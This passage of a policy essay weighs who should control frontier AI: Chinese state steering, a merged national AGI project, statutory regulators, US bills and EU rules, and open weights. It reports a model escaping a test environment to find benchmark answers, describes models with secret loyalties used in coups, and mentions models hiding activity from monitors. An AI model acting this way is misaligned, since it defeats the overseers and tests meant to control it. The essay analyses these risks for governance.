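According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese state has many ways to control its leading AI developers without nationalising them. It can review their cybersecurity, make them register models, allocate computing power, direct state purchases and give instructions through party and government channels. Americans' common assumption that Beijing could nationalise these companies overnight is therefore partly true but mostly misleading, in the Cairo Review's view. A takeover could also drive away the researchers and slow the work that made a company valuable. The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering". Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", which suit a system where the state builds much of the infrastructure and private companies compete using it.

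The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use American developers' models. It expects Beijing to consider tougher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, or if the United States crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing and mandatory government access.

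Beijing extended its control over exports in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad. Foreign customers could still use the same model through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). The proposal also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October, and the public had until 15 November to comment on the rules.

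Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced this on 22 October (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It also assured companies that they could continue commercialising their models as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so customers would have noticed little difference, but officials now had a formal role in the process.

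The Chinese proposal is therefore mostly about custody, since it restricts transferring the technology but leaves its use through online services fairly open. The US government's June order concerned access, which China might also restrict. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. China's experience suggests that a state can have the last word without owning the developers. It doesn't support the argument from legitimacy, though, because Chinese voters can't remove the officials who make these decisions.

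### One national project

In the most complete form of government control, a government would merge its country's frontier developers into one project, keep custody of the models, and decide whether to release them and who can use them. The usual aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes the main safety argument for reducing the number of projects. Each additional project is another chance for somebody to release a dangerous system recklessly or use it maliciously. Suppose five independent projects each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single, equally careful project. The difference is smaller if all five would fail for the same reason,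 or if the single project is less careful because no competitor is watching it. The essay reaches no conclusion, since government control could also turn a race between companies into a worse one between hostile states.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought agrees that merging Western AGI projects would reduce racing between Western companies. But regulation could reduce it too, and a merger would remove competitors' reasons to inspect each other's systems and to publish safety work to look responsible.

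The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down just before superintelligence, when safety work may be most valuable. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so there is currently little time to spare. But China might respond by combining its own developers, and a larger bureaucracy could slow the American project. Officials who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause it.

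A merger could make model weights harder or easier to steal. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more attractive target, perhaps leading China to attack earlier and harder. Forethought thinks centralisation would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than China. A merger isn't the only way to get better security, since the government could also protect several companies at once or require them to meet a high standard.

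Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. It presents this as a rough judgement, but thinks nobody should be very confident of the opposite. A government could make power less concentrated by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But it could also withdraw that permission, whereas separate companies have to sell access to survive. Forethought has since explored a project shared between governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

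### What happens when soldiers can't refuse

The main objection to giving the state so much control is that AI could free rulers from their need for other people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how states have depended on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, which gave governments reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

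Advanced AI could remove this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use it to seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part or leak the plan, with AI systems that obey only the leader.

Someone who controls training could give a model a secret loyalty. The model might pass its security tests, go into military robots and later take orders from that person instead of the lawful commander. It could also give its successors the same loyalty while helping to train them. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, leaving anyone who wanted to resist without a comparable system.

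A single national project would create this exclusive access by design. But the argument applies to company heads as well as presidents. A chief executive may be better placed than any politician to build a secret loyalty into a model, and can use a powerful model internally while the public has a weaker one, so leaving every decision with developers would not remove the danger.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and replacing an army would take many reliable robots as well as capable models. But a leader might not need to replace the army. Replacing the analysts and clerks who run a surveillance programme would take far less machinery and would remove many of the people who might object.

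Supporters of government control can reply that the power to stop a release gives an official neither the model nor an army of loyal machines. The danger comes mainly from exclusive custody and command, so it applies much less to testing or a temporary halt than to a national project. This is a good reply as long as the government's powers stay limited. The Cairo Review expects each crisis to bring demands for more authority, so anyone defending limited powers also needs a way to keep them from growing.

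Supporters of government control can also point out that courts, legislatures and elections constrain a president in ways that don't apply to a company's chief executive. But courts depend on officials and police to enforce their rulings, and AI might replace those people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want protections that still work when fewer people are involved. Developers would set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups. Governments would buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A merger of those suppliers would make that last protection impossible, at least within one country.

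Some supporters would accept a greater risk of tyranny at home to avoid domination by a foreign dictatorship. Forethought treats this as a real trade-off and doesn't claim to know how to weigh the two risks.

### States that are too strong or too weak

A government can also have too little power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Liberty survives in this corridor because the state is strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside it, the state is either a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses its people or an "absent Leviathan" that is too weak to protect them.

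AGI could make a state stronger or weaker. A government could analyse camera footage and financial records far more cheaply than before, while companies and private groups could use the same technology to hide their activities or overwhelm officials. If a company could defend itself, persuade the public and coordinate its supporters better than the state could, elections would no longer decide who was in charge. This risk is the best answer that supporters of government control have to the fear of coups, though it justifies a capable state rather than an unrestrained one. Bullock and colleagues recommend institutions that keep meaningful human oversight and technology that protects privacy.

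They also describe how a state could become oppressive without a coup. In 2022 an American regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police officers usually overlook such offences, but the software made every one visible. If AI made it easy to enforce every law, officials could punish offences that people had never expected anyone to notice. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would not prevent this, since many laws are tolerable partly because nobody enforces them fully.

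## The case for a regulator created by law

Under a third position, companies build the models, outsiders test them, and a public body may stop or reverse a release. The body may act only on grounds listed in a statute, and it must give reasons that a court can review. This would prevent a developer from continuing to sell a model that outside testers had found too dangerous, or an official from holding one back because its maker had angered the White House.

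Supporters of a regulator created by law most often compare it to aviation regulators. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs and can ground a type that turns out to be unsafe.

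Amodei didn't want this in 2023 and 2024. He writes that nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026 he thought that Mythos had made the risk of cyberattacks clear, that biological risks might follow soon, and that disclosure was no longer enough.

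### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations (a tenth of California's threshold) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that built something dangerous before it had many customers. The rules concern four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

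Suppose this law applied to the developer of M, the imaginary model from the first section. The company would test M for the four risks and publish a summary when it released the model. At least every six months, it would also report on the risk from all its models, including any substantially riskier ones it used only internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about the size of the risk. The evaluator could generally publish whatever it thought relevant, except confidential information.

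A government agency would check these documents against a short list of violations. It could act if the company had skipped a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

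Anthropic offers several checks on the agency, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to sue and let a judge impose the remedy. In an emergency it might act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a remedy in an expedited review. The most important check is that the agency would need a violation from the list before it could act, and its own opinion of the risk wouldn't be enough. This would restrain an official who disliked a company, though deciding that an evaluator is "unqualified" leaves some room for abuse.

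This is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner needs its certificate before it carries passengers, but Anthropic's text ties the outside review to the six-monthly risk report, not to each launch. A developer could therefore release a model between reviews, and millions of people could be using it before the evaluator published anything. Anthropic also presents the power to block as a range of options and says legislators could start with a lighter version.

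### Five principles in November

The June proposal was mainly about releases. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which also cover training. Lifland quotes most of them in full.

Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models. Evaluators embedded in each company, with roughly the same access as an employee, would verify that its safety practices worked as described. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

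The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, developers have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, each model would build its successor without any human understanding the process. He wants the law to stop companies well short of that point by requiring the 60-to-90-day waiting period described in the section on developers. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

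Amodei's last principle is to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. In September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary, he had suggested two ways to do this. The law could limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or an agency could block models that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer instead of just slowing everyone down. Lifland, who thinks the science of risk assessment is still immature, would rather limit computing power. An inspector can probably measure computing power more reliably than anyone can judge whether safety has kept up with capability. However, a limit on computing power treats careful and careless companies alike.

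Parekh points out that the power to block training and the capability thresholds together amount to something close to a licence to train, and that this got less attention than anything else in the essay. They are also hard to reconcile with the June proposal, in which Anthropic wanted an agency that could act only on listed violations. The agency Amodei describes in November would decide when capability had outrun safety and how long companies must wait, which are the kinds of judgement the June list would have ruled out. A statute could still require the agency to give reasons and allow appeals, but a court would find it much harder to review a finding that a model was "too capable for its safeguards" than a finding that "the evaluator had no access".

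### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal framework, on 2 June 2026, about a week before Anthropic's proposal. OpenAI would make CAISI a permanent institution with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by it before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes.

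The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, but it could still release the model against CAISI's advice. The evaluation would also have a statutory deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's blueprint would put some pressure on companies in other ways. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine internal deployments, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, so the government would learn about models before anyone tried to launch them. Federal agencies couldn't use models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, so an uncooperative company would lose them as customers. Companies would also remain liable for severe harms. But each lab would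 still decide whether to release its own models, even though OpenAI says in the blueprint that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

On 18 June the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a critique of the blueprint under OpenAI's own title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). It marks up the text provision by provision and asks what it would take to make the blueprint work. Khan concludes that an evaluator who can't withhold permission isn't really a gate, and compares the arrangement to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure requirement attached. Khan thinks publicity beforehand and liability afterwards may be enough for most risks, but they aren't enough for the worst ones, such as a biological attack, because a lawsuit can't undo the harm.

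The deadline makes this worse, because the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. A House draft from the same week implied funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects CAISI's main difficulty to be hiring experts, whom the companies pay far more. A missed deadline could instead trigger a time-limited extension. That seems a fair compromise, since a company would know its maximum wait and officials couldn't block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. Khan accepts that OpenAI had a respectable reason for withholding the veto, which was to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public. But withholding it removes the only means of blocking a model outright.

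### Two bills in the House

On 23 July 2026 members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that address different parts of the problem. LegiScan's page for one of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists six sponsors from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill went to two committees. Erin Houchin, another sponsor, said in a statement from Trahan's office that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

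The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The main duties start once a developer has spent $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. It must then publish a framework, comply with it and pay for an annual audit by a firm in which it has no financial interest. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also face assessments by "independent verification organisations" that the Under Secretary licenses.

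These verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, as well as whether it had followed its own rules. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. But the people who benefit may not be the people who would suffer the damage, and the company selling the model has an incentive to overestimate the benefits.

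Under the licensing rules, a verifier loses its licence if a model it assessed turns out not to have met the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This should discourage easy approvals, though it may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise its computing threshold but not lower it. This looks like a mistake, because Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less computing power over time.

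The other bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), is about emergencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large providers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The bill covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

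After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The department could then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a model concealing what it is doing from a monitoring system. They also include any case where a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that last category is very broad, because today's models fairly often pursue unintended goals in small ways.

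The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Disobeying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the finding behind the order, but the bill doesn't require a published explanation.

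The Kill Switch Act would probably do little to prevent a first disaster. An alarming test result wouldn't be enough for an order, because the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked an outside company, the kind of event Houchin described the day the bill was introduced, lawyers could argue for months about whether it counted as an incident.

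The table compares the three company proposals with this bill.

| | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November | OpenAI, June | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developer, then an independent evaluator or an agency | Developer, embedded evaluators, and an agency or licensed testers | Developer, CAISI and certified assessors | Nobody in advance |
| Who can block | A court at an agency's request, or the agency itself | The government | Nobody but the developer | Secretary of Homeland Security |
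| What triggers a block | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Unacceptable risk, or capability that outruns safeguards | Nothing | An incident outside structured testing |
| Deadline | Emergency orders lapse unless a court upholds them | 60 to 90 days before a model may help with research | Developer may release if CAISI is late | Five days to answer a petition |
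| Appeal | Expedited court review | A defined process, without details | No order to appeal | Petition, then a federal appeals court |
| Power over training | None | Can block a run | Assesses progress only | None stated |

The companies disagree most about who can block a model, and this disagreement had grown by December. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence that, Parekh observes, give the government no role.

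### What the law already requires

Existing statutes are closer to OpenAI's blueprint than to Anthropic's. California's SB 53 mainly requires published frameworks and reports to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks from developers with over $500 million in revenue. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of the three laws gives officials a general power to stop a release.

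The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including through direct technical access. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the Union as a whole, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with New York's $1 million.

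So a regulator that can test a model, restrict it and answer to a court already exists, though its orders apply only to the European market. Even this regulator has little power over training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 operations, and it may learn this partway through a run. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far the exemption extends.

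Legislators have tended to choose disclosure because stricter bills fail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies comparison of American state bills with foreign laws up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers, before training a model, to have a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. A year later he signed SB 53, which has neither requirement. What a state can pass therefore depends partly on what the industry has been willing to accept, and another incident may do more to change that than further argument.

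### Whether federal law should replace state law

Federal politicians have tried several times to override, or preempt, these state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, without a federal safety law to replace them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, and in June 2026 he was urging Congress to supersede them, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. That month Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create a federal regime for frontier AI and suspend state rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act supplies the text for one part of that draft (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

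The companies again differ on whether federal law should override state law. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the common features of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add the role for CAISI, and then bar states from regulating the same risks. A single set of rules would spare developers from reconciling several definitions of an incident. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own proposal, and only for the functions Congress took over, such as licensing evaluators. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz agrees on frontier models, but thinks Congress could reasonably set uniform rules on matters such as deepfakes or content labels.

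Khan sees a problem with OpenAI's order of events. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests, standards and certified assessors. If preemption came first, developers would no longer have enforceable duties in California, and the federal evaluation wouldn't work yet. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal system was running. Neither bill is likely to settle the matter soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it will need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

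### Can a regulator know enough?

Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, and Amodei concedes that this can make rules both ineffective and burdensome. The problem is unusually bad for frontier AI because, as Khan notes, there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, two of the main dangers in OpenAI's blueprint. Even writing definitions takes time. In 2022 Congress told companies to report serious cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

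One reply is that developers don't know enough either. Anthropic dropped its own pause pledge partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. If both sides are uncertain, the company's advantage is smaller than it looks, and the question becomes who should bear the consequences of a wrong guess. The June proposal also requires less of officials than critics assume. An agency lawyer who couldn't train a model can still establish that an evaluator had only two days and no access to the strongest one. But this works only if there are competent evaluators, and Anthropic admits that evaluation is not yet a mature profession. The November principles would require much more of the agency itself.

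### Capture

An agency may come to serve the industry it supervises. Economists call this regulatory capture, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that it is the normal outcome, since companies care intensely about the rules while voters hardly follow them. It can happen without bribery, because AI companies employ most of the experts, so an agency has to recruit from them, and its staff may hope to go back.

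Khan thinks the most durable influence comes through measurement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers and to rely partly on data they supply. Whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, so Congress could pass a neutral law and still end up with a regime shaped by industry. Auditors have a more familiar problem, which is that the companies they audit pay them.

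There are decent remedies for most of this. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, rating them, and randomly assigning the best ones to companies in high-stakes cases, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. Khan would have the agency publish its methods, get them independently validated and keep control of the final wording. With only about five frontier developers, the government could also do the assessments itself instead of creating a private profession. The FRONTIER Act's regulations would go through public notice and comment, which at least lets outsiders object before a rule takes effect. But none of these remedies closes the pay gap, and an agency that can't hire good people will depend on companies whatever the statute says.

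The other danger is that politicians capture the regulator. A president could use a safety agency to reward friendly developers and delay the rest. That is why Anthropic wants equally capable models held to the same standard, and why it matters so much whether the agency must go to court or can act alone.

### Who gains from the rules

When a leading company asks for regulation, people suspect that it wants to keep competitors out. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), an article on the conservative American site The Patriot Post, asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules. The worry has some basis, because testing, security and audits have large fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can absorb more easily than a newcomer. Khan compares OpenAI's requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it tries to reach the frontier.

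The spending thresholds address much of this concern. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit, and a university laboratory or a small company adapting someone else's model would have no obligations under either Anthropic's proposal or the FRONTIER Act's main provisions. A waiting period would also apply first to whichever company was ahead, and Karpf, one of Amodei's harshest critics, describes Anthropic as the company currently winning the race. There is still a tradeoff in choosing the threshold. A test based on revenue alone would spare newcomers but miss a secretive company with a huge budget and no product. Testing for spending instead would cover that company, along with every well-funded challenger.

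A company's interest in a rule is a reason for someone else to write it, even if the rule is good. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, repeats his comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal authority. The comparison is an argument against trusting Anthropic's voluntary steps, and a fairly good argument for the kind of law Anthropic says it wants. Khan adds that legislators need their own capacity to develop policy, since merely ratifying a company's draft would hardly count as democratic control.

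Open-weight models are the hardest case for any such regulator. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't see most of the incidents it would have to report, and neither the developer nor the Secretary of Homeland Security can shut down the copies. A regulator could stop a domestic company from publishing the weights, but it would have no such power over Moonshot or DeepSeek.

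## The case for spreading the technology widely

Some people are glad that no regulator can shut down a model once its weights are public. They don't want any company, president or agency to control the most advanced models, because whoever does may abuse that power or be succeeded by someone who will. They would rather have many developers and widely held copies of the models. A customer refused by one developer could then go to another, and an official who used AI against the public would face people with comparable tools. Research on AI-enabled coups supports part of this argument, since one of the main risks it identifies is a small group having exclusive access to the strongest systems.

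### Builders who come to govern

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks people have moved too quickly from that danger to the conclusion that a few companies should control access. His main example is an Anthropic policy from the summer of 2026 that let the company secretly make some of its model's answers worse for anyone who appeared to be using it to train a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The company had publicly accused others of copying its models through fraudulent accounts, but Konwinski objects that it "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

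Marcin Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power private governance. A company's contracts and technical choices set conditions that matter to society, and the people affected can't easily negotiate them. Marciniak sees the greatest risk where people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, and can't see how the provider makes decisions or get them reviewed. Anthropic's policy only partly fits this description. Users didn't know about it and so could hardly appeal, but most could have switched to OpenAI or Google.

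Marciniak writes about human rights in the European Union, where the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of the sciences, among other things. A university may be legally free to study frontier models but lack the computing power to check claims about them. But the Charter binds EU institutions and member states, and doesn't turn every private business decision into a rights claim. Marciniak therefore treats concentration as a risk to people's rights, not as a violation in itself.

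The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that has long criticised the technology industry, thinks the problem extends beyond access. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West (2024), argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a handful of companies have also shaped what AI researchers consider good work, through jobs, conferences and measures of success. *Artificial Power* (2025), also from the institute, adds that the belief in ever larger models suits the companies that own the most data and computing power. The institute and Konwinski agree about who has too much power, but the institute wants to reject the race towards large-scale AI, while Konwinski wants more people to be able to join it.

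### What each measure would transfer

Publishing a model's weights transfers more control than any other measure. The developer still decides what to train and whether to release it. After release, anyone with suitable hardware can decide who uses their copy, which safeguards it keeps and how long it stays in service. Neither the developer nor its government can then withdraw the model.

In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open weights. The 235 companies that signed it include Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because outsiders may be unable to detect a breach or a failure. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's business often predicts its view. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while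 OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold. But OpenAI signed the letter anyway, and Nvidia says the world needs both open and closed models.

Publicly funded computing would let universities, small companies and regulators train and test models that they couldn't otherwise afford. They would then have a say in what gets trained, and could check a developer's claims without relying on that developer for cloud credits. The signatories of the July letter also ask for wider access to computing, along with shared datasets and evaluation tools, according to The National CIO Review's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*. But whoever allocates the computing would control who can use it, so Marciniak wants the allocation to be transparent. A government with $1 billion could fund a thousand projects of $1 million each, but only part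 of one new frontier model, since Konwinski puts the full cost of such a model in the billions of dollars.

Competition law works less directly. It lets public authorities block some mergers and forbid practices such as forcing customers to buy two products together, but it doesn't give anyone a say over a particular model. It is meant here to keep enough independent companies in the market that none can set the terms alone. Marciniak proposes that authorities examine chips, cloud contracts, models and distribution together, because models that look like rivals may depend on the same supplier. Amazon and Google, for example, both back Anthropic while developing their own models.

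Antitrust cases take years. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, and won in August 2024. The EU's Digital Markets Act tries to avoid such delays by imposing duties on the largest platforms in advance. Even if enforcement were fast, having more independent developers would raise the chance that one of them is reckless, which is the main safety argument for merging them.

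Interoperability, the ability of systems from different companies to work together, makes it practical for customers to leave a supplier. A hospital that can move its data and software to another model is less exposed to a price rise or a sudden withdrawal, such as that of Fable 5 in June. Marciniak suggests that governments demand documented interfaces, records that the customer can export, access for auditors and a credible exit plan when they buy AI systems. Exported data is of little use if no other system can read it. Customers who can switch still have no say in what the next developer trains or which safeguards it adds.

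### Copies that nobody can recall

The July letter itself concedes the main objection, according to AI News's summary, which is that once a developer publishes weights, modified versions are hard to trace, people can remove the safeguards, and there is no way to recall the model. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and someone who has the weights can train it to comply instead. Account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover the use of a private copy. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, come to about 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast, and people can run them on machines with no internet connection.

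Besides criminal use, another concern is that a developer can't fully withdraw an open model that misbehaves. In August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A developer with a closed model could have taken it offline while engineers investigated, as OpenAI did with its own models in September. Moonshot, K3's developer, could stop offering the model through its service, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

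Supporters of open weights reply that the people protecting computer systems need strong models too, including those a closed developer would never invite into a programme like Glasswing. An attacker needs only one good model, however obtained, while defenders have thousands of systems to protect. Sharing the model helps most where a defender can use it to find and fix a security flaw before an attacker exploits it. It helps much less against a biological weapon, because a hospital with the same model as the attacker still has to develop and distribute a treatment.

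### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability before it publishes the weights. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It traced the ability to security material in the training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding work.

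Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

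One advantage of this approach over training a model to refuse is that it is harder to undo. Removing a refusal recovers an ability the model already had, but anyone who wants to restore what Moonshot left out has to find suitable data and train a very large model on it. Still, 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. Most of it probably comes from general coding skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

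Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do, not to make K3.1 Pro harmless. It says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capabilities should spread gradually and that open access helps people who maintain old, neglected code. Yet DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker put off by Moonshot's cuts already had a slightly better alternative. When there are many developers, the least cautious one determines what everyone can download. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

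### What attackers have done so far

The best evidence of actual misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their computers. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining software designed for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software lets AI agents search a target exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and keep going at little cost. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

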